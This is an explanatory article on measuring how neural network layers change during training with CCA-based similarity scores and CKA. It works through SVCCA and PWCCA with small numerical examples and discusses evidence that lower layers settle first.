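# Comparing neural network representations across training checkpoints with CCA and CKA

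## How a layer is compared between two checkpoints

One way to study how a neural network changes during training is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at different moments. Researchers run the same inputs through two checkpoints, record the activity of one layer in each, and compute a single score for how similar the two recordings are. From 2017 they used methods built on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical technique that finds the best-correlated pairs of directions in two sets of variables. Since 2019 the usual choice has been centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one recording match those in the other. The best-known finding is that layers near the input reach their final form before layers near the output. How far that finding can be trusted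 depends on which differences between recordings the scores don't detect.

### From a layer to a table of numbers

A network is a chain of layers, and a layer is a set of units called neurons. Given an input, each neuron produces one number, its activation. The activation is typically a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, passed through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training changes the weights in many small steps.

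Pythia, a family of language models, has public checkpoints that can be compared. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports 154 checkpoints for each model size it studies. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) lists the steps at which they were saved: step 0, before any training, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000.

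To compare checkpoints, a researcher runs the same n inputs through each one and records the activations of a layer with p neurons in a table with n rows and p columns. This table is called the activation matrix, or the layer's representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition throughout its survey of more than 50 similarity measures. Each row shows how the layer encodes one input, and each column shows how one neuron responds to all the inputs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that brought CCA to this problem, starts from the columns. It defines a neuron as its list of responses to the dataset and a layer as the space that those lists span. Under both definitions the representation depends on the inputs, so a score computed on photographs would not show whether two checkpoints represent drawings differently.

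A convolutional layer, the standard kind in image networks, outputs a grid of positions for each image, with several channels at each position, so its output must be flattened into a table before comparison. When Raghu and colleagues compare a layer with itself at another point in training, the positions line up, so they treat each position in each image as a separate row. When they compare two different layers, the positions may not correspond, so they use one row per image and a column for each combination of position and channel.

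The last preparation step is to centre each column by subtracting its mean. A value of 2 then means 2 above that neuron's average on these inputs. If a neuron's activation only rises by a constant amount during training, the next layer can compensate for the shift, and centring removes it from the comparison.

### Why not compare neuron by neuron?

Two layers can be compared by correlating each neuron with its counterpart, but separately trained networks have no predefined counterparts because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) instead searched for the best pairing, matching each neuron in one network with the most strongly correlated neuron in the same layer of another. They used four image classifiers that differed only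 in their random starting weights and reached nearly identical accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%.

In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some neurons had no close match. One hypothesis is that two networks represent the same features with different numbers of neurons. If one uses six filters to represent faces and the other uses five, a one-to-one pairing matches the sixth filter with an almost unrelated neuron. The broader conclusion was that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular axes within them.

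Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) reached a compatible result with a different method in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. They joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, allowing only a reordering and rescaling of neurons at the join. At most layers this reduced accuracy by less than about 10%, a surprisingly small drop, but an unrestricted linear connection did clearly better. So separately trained networks differ in more than the order and scale of their neurons.

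The shuffling problem doesn't arise within a single training run, because neuron 17 at step 3,000 is still neuron 17 at step 143,000, with the same connections. But the way the layer divides information among its neurons can change. The next layer first computes the weighted sums XW, where X is the activation matrix and W is the next layer's weight matrix. If we rotate the activations, replacing X with XQ, where Q is a rotation matrix, and apply the opposite rotation to the weights, replacing W with QᵀW, the product is still XW because QQᵀ is the identity. Every column of the activation matrix may therefore change while the next layer's weighted sums stay the same. Doubling all activations and halving the weights also leaves these sums unchanged.

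Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have this freedom. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that rotating the signal between a transformer's blocks by any orthogonal matrix leaves the network's outputs identical if the weights are adjusted to match. The proof covers transformers whose normalisation step divides each signal by its length, which rotation doesn't change. They also show how to convert transformers that use the other common type of normalisation to this form.

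*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether training actually uses this freedom in a small Pythia model with 70 million parameters. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a learned dictionary of directions. At layer 3, the dictionary explained 0.907 of the variance on the checkpoint it was trained on. It failed to transfer between steps 3,000 and 143,000, where explained variance was −0.86, worse than always predicting the average. Fitting a single rotation raised the figure to 0.73. Rotation therefore accounted for most of the failure, though the remaining gap to 0.907 may reflect changes that no rotation can explain. This result covers only one layer of one small model. In a much smaller toy transformer, the dictionary transferred fairly well between two later checkpoints without correction, with explained variance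 of 0.90 to 0.95.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the same difficulty in general terms: checkpoints may use different axes, so a feature found at one does not automatically have a counterpart at another.

A score that ignores rotation is harder to justify for a ReLU layer than for the signal between transformer blocks, because individual neurons have a distinct role in a ReLU layer that they lack between blocks. Godfrey and colleagues showed that if one rotates the values going into a ReLU, changing the following weights generally can't undo it. Such changes can only undo reordering neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. They checked this on a small image network by transforming one layer, freezing everything up to it, and retraining the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Random rotations did significantly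 more lasting damage than random reorderings and rescalings.

### Variance and principal components

A layer of two neurons and four inputs is enough to show the remaining ideas.

| Input | Raw activations | Centred | Centred, then rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7 | 3, 3 | 4.24, 0 |
| B | 6, 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| C | 4, 5 | −1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| D | 2, 1 | −3, −3 | −4.24, 0 |

The variance of a neuron is the average of its squared centred activations. Both neurons here have variance 5, for a total of 10. The four points lie close to the diagonal because the two neurons rise and fall together. That diagonal is the first principal component, the direction in which the points vary most, and the variance along it is 9. The second principal component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and the variance along it is 1. The first component therefore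 accounts for 90% of the layer's variance on these inputs, which can't be seen from each neuron's variance alone.

The singular value decomposition finds these directions by factoring the centred matrix into three parts, X = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal directions. S holds a singular value for the size of each direction, 6 and 2 in the example. Squaring these values and dividing by the number of inputs, four, gives back the variances 9 and 1. The columns of U show where each input falls along each direction. In the first column, A and D are at opposite ends, with B and C in the middle.

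Layers have hundreds or thousands of directions, many with very little variance. These low-variance directions may be noise, or they may contain something the network needs. SVCCA drops them before comparing layers, while CKA keeps them but gives them little influence. Many of the later problems with both measures come from how they treat these directions.

### Invariance

The last column of the table shows the same cloud of points, rotated, so the distance between every pair of inputs is unchanged (A and D are 8.49 apart before and after). Yet comparing the third and fourth columns neuron by neuron gives correlations of 0.95 for the first neuron and 0.32 for the second, as though the second had largely changed its function. A useful similarity score should be 1 here.

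A measure is invariant to a change in the representation if the change does not affect the score. Klabunde and colleagues discuss six families of such changes, three of which matter most for comparing checkpoints. Rotation, which here includes reflecting the representation and reordering its neurons, preserves all distances and angles between inputs. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number, which changes all distances by that factor and preserves angles.

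The widest family contains every invertible linear map, meaning any mixing and stretching of the neurons that a second linear map could reverse. It includes the other two families, but its maps need not preserve distances or angles. Tripling the second neuron's activations in the rotated table raises their variance from 1 to 9 and puts B and C, formerly the two closest inputs, as far apart as A and D. A following linear layer could undo the stretch by dividing its weights on that neuron by three, so Raghu and colleagues argued that a comparison should ignore all such maps, as CCA does. The 2019 paper that introduced CKA argued that this ignores too much, and CKA is invariant only to rotation and uniform scaling.

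A similarity measure cannot detect a change to which it is invariant, so a layer's activations may have rotated a great deal between two checkpoints even if its score stays at 1.

### Three ways to display the scores

A 12-layer model with 154 checkpoints produces 1,848 activation matrices and about 1.7 million possible pairs. Papers compare a small fraction of these pairs, usually arranging the comparisons in one of three ways.

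The most common display is the convergence curve, which plots a layer's similarity to its own final state against training time, usually with one line per layer. It is the natural way to see when each layer settles and in what order. Diehl Martinez and colleagues built theirs by computing CKA between each Pythia checkpoint they sampled and the last one, separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer.

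A layer map is a grid with layers along both sides. For a single checkpoint, it shows which layers resemble each other. Raghu and colleagues put the layers of a partly trained network on one side and those of the finished network on the other, and made such a grid at several points in training. The diagonal of each grid gives one point on each layer's convergence curve. The rest shows whether, say, the fourth layer halfway through training resembles the second layer at the end. Bright patches off the diagonal should be interpreted with some caution. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) points out that high similarity between layers in a transformer may partly reflect the pathway that copies the signal forward from block to block, and that two layers can have high CKA while encoding different features.

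The checkpoint map compares one layer with itself at every pair of checkpoints. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, made such maps for image classifiers trained for up to 4,000 epochs. Each row uses a different epoch as its reference, so the bottom row shows similarity to the untrained network and the top row shows similarity to the final one, which is the ordinary convergence curve. Periods of little change appear as bright squares along the diagonal, and the edge of a square marks a fast transition. In most of these experiments, they kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, small and constant. In many training runs, the learning rate is reduced towards the end, and a layer may then stop changing only because the steps have become tiny.

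### The final checkpoint as reference

Every convergence curve ends at 1 because its last point compares the final checkpoint with itself. This is true whether the layer settled early or was still drifting steadily when training stopped, and even if the run was cut off halfway. Only the earlier points are informative, and they depend on which checkpoint is last. If the run continued for another 50,000 steps, the same early checkpoints might get different scores.

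If a layer scores high against the final checkpoint early in training, it may also have either learned quickly or ended up close to where it began. Sharon and Dar found an example of the second in convolutional networks trained with Adam, a popular optimisation method. Late in training, the first layer was more similar to its random starting state than to its state at the epochs where the network did best on new data.

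The final checkpoint need not be the best one, either. Diehl Martinez and colleagues chose to study Pythia partly because small language models tend to get worse late in pretraining. In those models, a layer whose similarity to the final checkpoint rises towards 1 late in training is becoming more like the same layer in a worse network.

A representation can stop changing long before the network stops improving. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports this for small models trained on geometric tasks about cities, such as finding the distance between two of them. Principal-component plots at six checkpoints showed that the internal layout of the cities was essentially fixed within about the first 15% of training, while the loss kept falling slowly and accuracy kept rising. It is unclear what determines when the layout stops changing, though this seems to coincide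 with the first sharp drop in loss.

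## SVCCA and the first evidence that lower layers settle first (2017)

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) traces canonical correlation analysis to Harold Hotelling, who asked in 1936 how to weight and add up the variables in each of two sets so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. One of his examples used schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores. To compare checkpoints, we replace the children with the comparison inputs and the two sets of scores with the activations of a layer's neurons at two points in training.

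### Finding the best-correlated directions

Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices of one layer at two checkpoints, recorded on the same n inputs. If the vector w holds one weight per neuron, Xw is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations for each input. Ys is the same for Y, with weights s. CCA finds the w and s for which Xw and Ys correlate most strongly. It then repeats the search among pairs uncorrelated with all earlier ones, until one of the matrices has no directions left. The correlations of these pairs are the canonical correlations. They lie between 0 and 1, since flipping the sign of w makes any negative correlation positive.

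This doesn't require trial and error. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, give a compact derivation that starts from three covariance matrices:

Σxx = XᵀX/n, Σyy = YᵀY/n, Σxy = XᵀY/n

Σxx contains the variance of every neuron in X and the covariance of every pair of them, and Σyy does the same for Y. Σxy contains the covariance of each neuron in X with each neuron in Y. In these terms, the correlation to maximise is

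corr(Xw, Ys) = wᵀΣxy s / (√(wᵀΣxx w) · √(sᵀΣyy s))

The denominator is awkward because the neurons have different variances and correlate with each other, so it changes with every choice of weights. Whitening removes this problem. Multiplying X by Σxx^(−1/2), the inverse square root of its covariance matrix, produces new columns that each have variance 1 and don't correlate with one another. A long, thin cloud of points becomes round. In a round cloud, every direction has the same variance, so the denominator is 1 for any weights of unit length. With both layers whitened, the correlation depends on a single matrix:

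M = Σxx^(−1/2) Σxy Σyy^(−1/2)

The last step is a singular value decomposition, M = UΛVᵀ. The singular values on the diagonal of Λ are the canonical correlations, from highest to lowest. The best w is Σxx^(−1/2) times the first column of U, and the best s is Σyy^(−1/2) times the first column of V.

CCA's invariance comes from whitening. If one direction of X grows a thousandfold between two checkpoints, whitening shrinks it back and the score doesn't change. Whitening also removes differences in size between directions, so one that barely varies across the inputs counts as much as one that accounts for most of the layer's variance.

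### Four inputs, worked through

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and we run four inputs through it. The table lists the response patterns that the example needs.

| Input | a | b | a+b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

At an early checkpoint, the neurons respond with a and b. Each has variance 1 and their covariance is 0, so this layer is already white. At a later checkpoint, the neurons respond with a+b and b. A neuron-by-neuron comparison makes the first neuron appear to have changed, since a and a+b correlate at only 0.71. But subtracting the second neuron from the first recovers a exactly, so the next layer can still compute any weighted sum it could before. The later layer has variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1. After whitening, both singular values of M are 1, so CCA gives the two layers a mean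 correlation of 1.

Now suppose the later checkpoint has neurons a+b and c instead. These two don't correlate with each other, so whitening only divides a+b by √2. The matrix M then has 0.71 in both rows of its first column and 0 in both rows of its second. Its singular values are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The 1 is the correlation for the direction a+b, which both checkpoints contain. The 0 is the correlation between the remaining directions, a−b in the early checkpoint and c in the later one.

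Geometrically, each neuron's responses are a point in a space with one dimension per input, and two neurons span a plane. The pairs (a, b) and (a+b, b) span the same plane, while the plane of (a+b, c) meets it only along a line. The canonical correlations between two pairs are the cosines of the angles between their planes.

The picture also shows the problem with using too few inputs. Centred lists of four numbers occupy only three dimensions, so any two layers with three independent neurons would span the same space and score 1 on these inputs, whatever they encoded. A code tutorial for the method, notebook.community's *Introduction*, recommends 5 to 10 times as many inputs as neurons. Even then, unrelated data scores above 0. The tutorial compares 100 made-up neurons with 50 others over 2,000 inputs, all filled with independent random numbers, and the canonical correlations average 0.21.

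### The two steps of SVCCA

Before running CCA, Raghu and colleagues' method, SVCCA, applies a singular value decomposition to each activation matrix separately and keeps the directions with the largest singular values, enough to explain 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on these directions and averages the canonical correlations, dividing their sum by the number of directions in the smaller set.

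The SVCCA score was designed to ignore affine maps (linear maps plus a constant shift) because the next layer can compensate for them. This also lets researchers compare layers whose neurons have no natural correspondence, such as layers at different depths or in different networks.

SVCCA adds the extra step because CCA treats all directions equally, and Raghu and colleagues considered many low-variance directions to be mostly noise. Suppose a layer has 200 directions at each of two checkpoints, of which 50 are identical and the other 150 are small, unrelated noise. Plain CCA gives a mean correlation of about 0.25, while SVCCA drops the noise and gives 1.

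The SVCCA paper gives an example with three layers. Layer A has 50 directions, layer B has the same 50 plus 150 of noise, and layer C has the same 50 plus 150 others that are useful. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations between A and B, and 50 between A and C. The first step of SVCCA reduces B to 50 directions and leaves C with 200. However, A still gets an average score of 1 against both, because the average is taken over the size of the smaller set, which is 50 each time.

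This can also happen between checkpoints. If the later checkpoint has neurons a+b and c, and c is shrunk to a twentieth of its size, plain CCA still gives 0.5. But c now accounts for only about 0.12% of the layer's variance, so the 99% rule drops it. Only a+b remains, and it lies entirely within the plane of a and b. SVCCA therefore gives a perfect score of 1, even though half of what the early layer encoded has no counterpart among the directions kept.

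SVCCA isn't fully invariant to affine maps, because rescaling one neuron can change which directions the SVD step keeps. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) state that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the retained subspace stays the same. They also found that SVCCA fails to match corresponding layers across separately trained networks, which is one reason most researchers later moved to CKA.

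The result also depends on how the cut is defined. Raghu and colleagues describe it in the main text as keeping 99% of the variance, but the formula in their appendix sums singular values rather than their squares. This gives small directions more weight, so more of them are kept. In the example, a+b accounts for 99.9% of the variance but only 96.6% of the summed singular values, so the appendix formula keeps the small neuron and the score goes back to 0.5.

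The choice of cut also makes a large difference on real activations. The notebook.community tutorial uses 10,000 test images to compare the second hidden layer, which has 500 neurons, of two networks trained separately on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Directions compared | Trained networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 (plain CCA) | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Largest 20 of each (SVCCA) | 0.73 | 0.04 |

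The same two layers look rather different with a score of 0.41 and fairly similar with a score of 0.73. The tutorial describes these methods as mostly heuristics and warns that low-variance directions may carry real signal in some networks, such as those whose neurons saturate. An SVCCA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many directions were used to compute it.

### How many directions does a layer need?

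Dropping most of a layer's directions is reasonable if the network can work without them. To test whether it can, Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They ran SVCCA on corresponding layers and ranked the directions it found. Then they restricted one layer's output to the top k directions and measured accuracy without retraining.

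In a fully connected layer with 512 neurons, keeping only 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. Keeping individual neurons was much less efficient, whether they were chosen at random or by largest activation. Even 100 well-chosen neurons couldn't match the accuracy of the top 20 directions, which suggests that each direction was spread across at least five neurons on average.

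Raghu and colleagues also used SVCCA to compress networks. If a layer is restricted to k of its n directions, its outgoing weight matrix can be replaced with two thinner ones, which reduces the layer's computation to roughly k/n of the original. In one network, they compressed each of the last five layers to 0.35 of its original size with almost no loss of accuracy. They found the best directions by comparing a layer with the network's own output scores rather than with a second network.

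It is less clear that SVCCA was needed to find these directions. In a public review for the machine learning conference NIPS, a reviewer asked why the experiment ran CCA on two networks instead of taking the principal components of one, and suggested principal components as a baseline (NIPS, 2017). The experiment used individual neurons as baselines. Principal components would have been a much stronger baseline, since they can also combine neurons.

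If 25 of a layer's 512 directions account for nearly all of its effect on the output, a checkpoint comparison that averages over all 512 mostly describes directions that hardly affect the output. Suppose those 25 had reached their final form and the other 487 were still unrelated to theirs. Plain CCA would give 25/512, or about 0.05, even though the layer's effect on the output was nearly final. The 99% cut reduces this problem, but it selects directions by variance, and a direction with substantial variance may still be irrelevant to the task.

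### The learning-dynamics experiment

The evidence for bottom-up convergence comes from two networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was a convolutional network with 13 layers, counting normalisation and pooling steps. The other was a residual network, in which shortcut connections add earlier activations to later ones, built from three groups of ten blocks. At several points during training, Raghu and colleagues compared each layer of a network with every layer of the same network at the end of training.

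Comparing different layers of a convolutional network takes a lot of computation, because each position in each channel counts as a separate neuron. A layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 65,536 neurons, and their covariance matrix has about 4.3 billion entries. Raghu and colleagues avoided this by applying a discrete Fourier transform to each channel, which rewrites it as a sum of waves. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image, and the network treats image edges as wrapping around, different waves are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix then splits into 1,024 blocks of 64 by 64, with about 4.2 million entries in total. The transform is a kind of rotation, so it doesn't change the canonical correlations.

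Raghu's (2017) blog post on the work, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*, shows the resulting layer maps at 0%, 35%, 75% and 100% of training. The input, at the bottom left of each map, is the same at every checkpoint, so that corner is bright from the beginning. As training continues, the bright region extends along the diagonal towards the upper layers. Layers near the input come to resemble their final state before higher layers do.

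Raghu and colleagues describe layers as settling broadly from the bottom up, except for the very top ones. The labels may explain the exception. Once a network classifies most training images correctly, its output scores can't change much, but the layers just below can still produce those scores in many ways.

The paper's appendix plots the same comparison as convergence curves, which show the order more directly than the maps. The lower layers again approach their final state first. Another plot shows the same pattern in a stacked LSTM (a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time) trained to predict words in the Penn Treebank. All of this evidence comes from plots, and Raghu and colleagues set no threshold for when a layer has settled, so the results show the order in which layers settle but not when each one does.

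Some features of the maps come from the architecture rather than from learning. In the convolutional network, bright two-by-two squares mark batch-normalisation layers, which shift and rescale each channel of the previous layer. This is an affine transformation, so plain CCA would give a similarity of exactly 1 between the two layers. The measured similarity is slightly lower because the rescaling changes which directions make up the first 99% of variance, as in the four-input example. In the residual network, the shortcuts make layers resemble earlier ones, which produces stripes.

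### Does the order reflect learning?

*Contravariance Theory* (2026), a paper on why networks trained on similar hard tasks come to resemble each other, still cites SVCCA for the finding that lower layers converge first. But the 2017 evidence was fairly narrow. Two of the three NIPS reviewers asked for larger datasets, and the third raised two objections to the interpretation.

Lower layers might settle first because of the convolutional design, in which early layers have fewer parameters. A layer with a few thousand weights may have less to learn than one with a million. If so, the order would reflect how people build image networks more than how deep networks learn in general. The LSTM result is some evidence against this, since an LSTM has no image filters, but it is only one model.

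The same reviewer noticed that similarity seemed to stay fairly low until the very end of training and then jump to 1. The jump is automatic, because the final checkpoint is being compared with itself, but the low values just before it could have two explanations. The upper layers may still have been learning something important, or, as the reviewer suggested, noise in training may have kept changing them. SVCCA can't distinguish between the two because it weights all retained directions equally when it averages them. A layer whose important directions have settled while many others drift can get a similar score to a layer that is only partly trained.

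Lower layers also tend to start out more similar to their trained versions under any measure that is unaffected by linear maps. For example, a first-layer filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours computes a weighted sum of 27 numbers. If the layer includes 27 linearly independent filters both before and after training, the two sets of filters span the same 27-dimensional space. Plain CCA between their weighted sums would then be 1, however much training changed the filters. The ReLU that usually follows breaks this equality, and SVCCA may keep different directions at the two checkpoints, but some of the initial similarity probably remains. The effect is weaker in higher layers because more nonlinear steps separate them from the pixels. A convergence curve that starts high for this reason could be mistaken for fast learning, so the starting level of each curve matters as much as its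 rise.

SVCCA can show how close a layer is to its final state, but this is different from how useful the layer is, meaning how well the correct answer can be read from it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured usefulness directly by training a separate linear classifier, or probe, on each layer's activations. In a small, untrained convolutional network for MNIST digits, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, so random layers can already make a task much easier.

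### Freeze training

If lower layers finish early, there is little point in continuing to update them. Raghu and colleagues therefore tried freezing layers during training, and called the method freeze training. In the convolutional network, they froze each layer's weights at a point in training proportional to its depth, so layer 3 of 10 would stop learning 30% of the way through. In the residual network, they froze whole blocks on the same schedule.

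Freezing layers from the bottom up saves computation because it shortens the backward pass, which carries the error signal down from the output to compute how each weight should change. Once every layer below some point is frozen, the backward pass can stop there. The forward pass, which carries the input up to the output, still has to run through every layer.

Raghu and colleagues show the reduced cost as a plot rather than a percentage, but it is possible to estimate it. Brock, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *FreezeOut*, an independent paper on nearly the same idea, assume that a layer's backward pass costs as much as its forward pass. If layer i has forward cost cᵢ and learns for a fraction tᵢ of training, then

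saving = 1 − Σ(1 + tᵢ)cᵢ / Σ2cᵢ

For ten layers that use equal computation, the formula predicts a saving of 22.5% on the freeze-training schedule. With evenly spaced freezing, Brock and colleagues measured savings about 1.3 times what the formula predicted. The same ratio would raise this estimate to about 29%. The saving could be larger still in many image networks, because their early layers use the most computation.

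More surprisingly, Raghu and colleagues report that freezing also improved accuracy on new images for both networks, with curves averaged over ten runs. They compare freezing to early stopping, which ends training before a network begins to overfit, except that each layer has its own stopping point. In their conclusion, they are more cautious and describe the gain only as a potential benefit.

Brock and colleagues got more mixed results. Their version reduces each layer's learning rate smoothly to zero, starting with the first layer, and they tested it on CIFAR-10 and a harder dataset with 100 classes.

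| Architecture | Result of progressive freezing |
|---|---|
| DenseNet (dense shortcuts) | up to 20% less time, up to 3% more test error in relative terms |
| Wide ResNet (residual shortcuts) | about 20% less time, no loss of accuracy |
| VGG-16 (no shortcuts) | no benefit |

They suggested that shortcut connections may be important for the method to work. This fits poorly with the gain that Raghu and colleagues saw in a plain convolutional network, although the networks and schedules differed.

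Freeze training adds useful evidence for bottom-up convergence because it intervenes on training, while the similarity score ignores many changes. It shows that lower layers can stop learning early without harming the result, at least in these networks. It doesn't show that they would have stopped on their own, because the layers above a frozen layer keep learning and can adapt to its output, whether or not that layer had finished learning. Freezing the top layers first for the same amount of time would have tested whether the order mattered, but Raghu and colleagues report only the bottom-up schedule.

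The accuracy gain is slight evidence against the idea that the lower layers had finished learning by the time they were frozen. If they had, freezing them should have made almost no difference. The improvement suggests that they would otherwise have kept changing in ways that hurt performance on new images. Those changes might be small, or they might be affine changes that SVCCA can't detect, but they matter if stopping them helps.

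The schedule also followed a simple rule based on depth rather than the similarity curves. *AutoFreeze* (2021), which used SVCCA to check when layers settle during fine-tuning, points out that such a score requires the final weights, so it can't guide freezing during training. In *Egeria* (2022), freezing layers too soon reduced the accuracy of a 56-layer residual network by nearly 2%.

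## Projection-weighted CCA and the first studies of recurrent language models (2018)

SVCCA scores may have stayed fairly low until the very end of training because noise kept changing the layers. Morcos and colleagues looked for this noise in the individual canonical correlations, then proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which replaces SVCCA's plain average with a weighted one.

### Directions that keep changing

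Morcos and colleagues studied convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and LSTM language models trained on two text collections, the Penn Treebank and the larger WikiText-2. They compared a layer at many checkpoints with the same layer at the end of training, and plotted all the canonical correlations from highest to lowest. In each network, performance almost reached its final level well before the end of training, when most of the correlations were still far from their final values.

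In a second test, Morcos and colleagues tracked particular directions over time. They ran CCA between an early checkpoint and one halfway through training, then picked the 100 directions with the highest correlations and the 100 with the lowest. They measured how similar each group was to the layer at other checkpoints. The high-correlation group stayed stable for the rest of training, while the low-correlation group quickly decorrelated. They called the stable directions "signal" and the unstable ones "noise", and concluded that a network has learned what the task requires by about the midpoint of training.

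Some of the contrast comes from how Morcos and colleagues chose the groups. Directions picked for their low correlation with the halfway checkpoint will look especially unstable at that checkpoint, and the unstable group's curve does spike there, which they attribute to the selection. The second half of training is better evidence because it was not used to choose the groups.

The test shows that some directions last and others don't. Calling the others noise implies that the network doesn't need them, and the evidence for this is mostly that they were still changing after performance had levelled off. It also fits the SVCCA result that 25 of a layer's 512 directions were nearly enough for full accuracy. But a direction can change and still be useful. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two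 inputs is true. A network can compute XOR through several intermediate representations, and no linear map fully converts one into another. If a network drifted between them during training, the canonical correlations would fall even though it was still computing the same function.

Morcos and colleagues don't report deleting the 100 unstable directions to see whether accuracy drops, which would directly test whether they are noise. A NIPS reviewer was convinced that the method was useful, but noted that the paper had not explored how a direction's stability relates to its importance or to generalisation. Calling these directions "noise" is therefore a plausible guess that the experiment didn't establish.

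### Projection weighting

PWCCA weights each direction by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for, on the hypothesis that directions accounting for more activity matter more. It doesn't measure stability, and *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022) points out that this weighting is simpler than tracking which directions settle during training.

Let xⱼ be the centred activations of neuron j, and let hᵢ be the layer's activity along its i-th canonical direction, with one value per input, scaled to length 1. If ρᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation, then

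α̃ᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

αᵢ = α̃ᵢ / Σₖ α̃ₖ

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ

The inner product ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is large when neuron j varies strongly along direction i. Summing its absolute value over all neurons gives the direction's raw weight, and the second line makes the weights sum to 1. The score lies between 0 and 1, and Morcos and colleagues usually plot 1 minus the score as a distance.

All the weights come from one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the result, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The earlier four-input example, in which neurons a and b became a+b and c, shows how much the choice of layer can matter. The two checkpoints in that example shared only the direction a+b.

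| Later checkpoint | Plain CCA | SVCCA (99% of variance) | PWCCA, weights from early layer | PWCCA, weights from later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a+b and c | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| a+b and c/20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

In the second row, almost all of the later layer's activity lies along a+b, which the early layer also had, so the later layer's weights give 0.97. But half of the early layer's activity lies along a−b, which has disappeared, so the early layer's weights give 0.50. Both values are reasonable, since 0.97 measures how much of the later layer was already present and 0.50 measures how much of the early layer survived. A convergence curve drawn with PWCCA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checkpoint supplied the weights.

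Kornblith and colleagues point out that PWCCA is closely related to linear regression, which helps explain its asymmetry. If we square both the inner products and the correlations, the weighted average becomes the share of one layer's variance that a linear regression on the other can predict. In the second row, the early layer predicts 99.9% of the later layer's variance, while the later layer predicts only 50% of the early one's. Linear CKA, which largely replaced PWCCA, is symmetric. *When Neural Networks Using Different Sensors Create Similar Features* (2021) describes linear CKA as weighting the canonical correlations by the variance of both layers, whereas PWCCA uses the variance of only one.

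The weights also make PWCCA less invariant than CCA. Suppose a direction contributes 1 to each of two neurons, for a raw weight of 2. Rotating the layer can put all of that activity into a single neuron, which lowers the weight to √2, or about 1.41, even though the direction is just as strong. Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as invariant to uniform scaling but not to rotation. If a layer has only rotated between two checkpoints, the score is still 1, because every canonical correlation is 1 and so is any weighted average of them. The weights can shift the score when some directions have changed and others haven't, as usually happens during training.

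### Does the weighting find the signal?

Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA on artificial data with a known answer. For the first layer, they generated k signal neurons from random numbers, with k between 20 and 199, and added enough noise neurons to bring the total to 200. Each neuron had one value for each of 2,000 made-up inputs. For the second layer, they rotated the signal and generated fresh noise, so the two layers shared exactly k directions.

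With k = 20, the other 180 directions have nothing in common, so the plain mean would be only about 0.1 if chance correlations didn't raise it. The plain mean was extremely sensitive to the signal-to-noise ratio, PWCCA was largely robust to it, and SVCCA fell in between. This partly answers another NIPS reviewer, who asked why PWCCA was necessary when SVCCA already removed noise. PWCCA also avoids SVCCA's sharp cutoff, though in at least one experiment Morcos and colleagues combined the weights with a threshold that removed low-variance directions. They also considered averaging only the statistically significant correlations, using a test by Bartlett, but found that this took a lot of computation.

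An important limitation of the artificial test is that the noise was designed to be much smaller than the signal. Morcos and colleagues justify this with work on network compression, where removing small weights does little harm. But that work is about small weights, while PWCCA discounts small activations. If a real layer had useful directions with little variance, PWCCA would discount them too.

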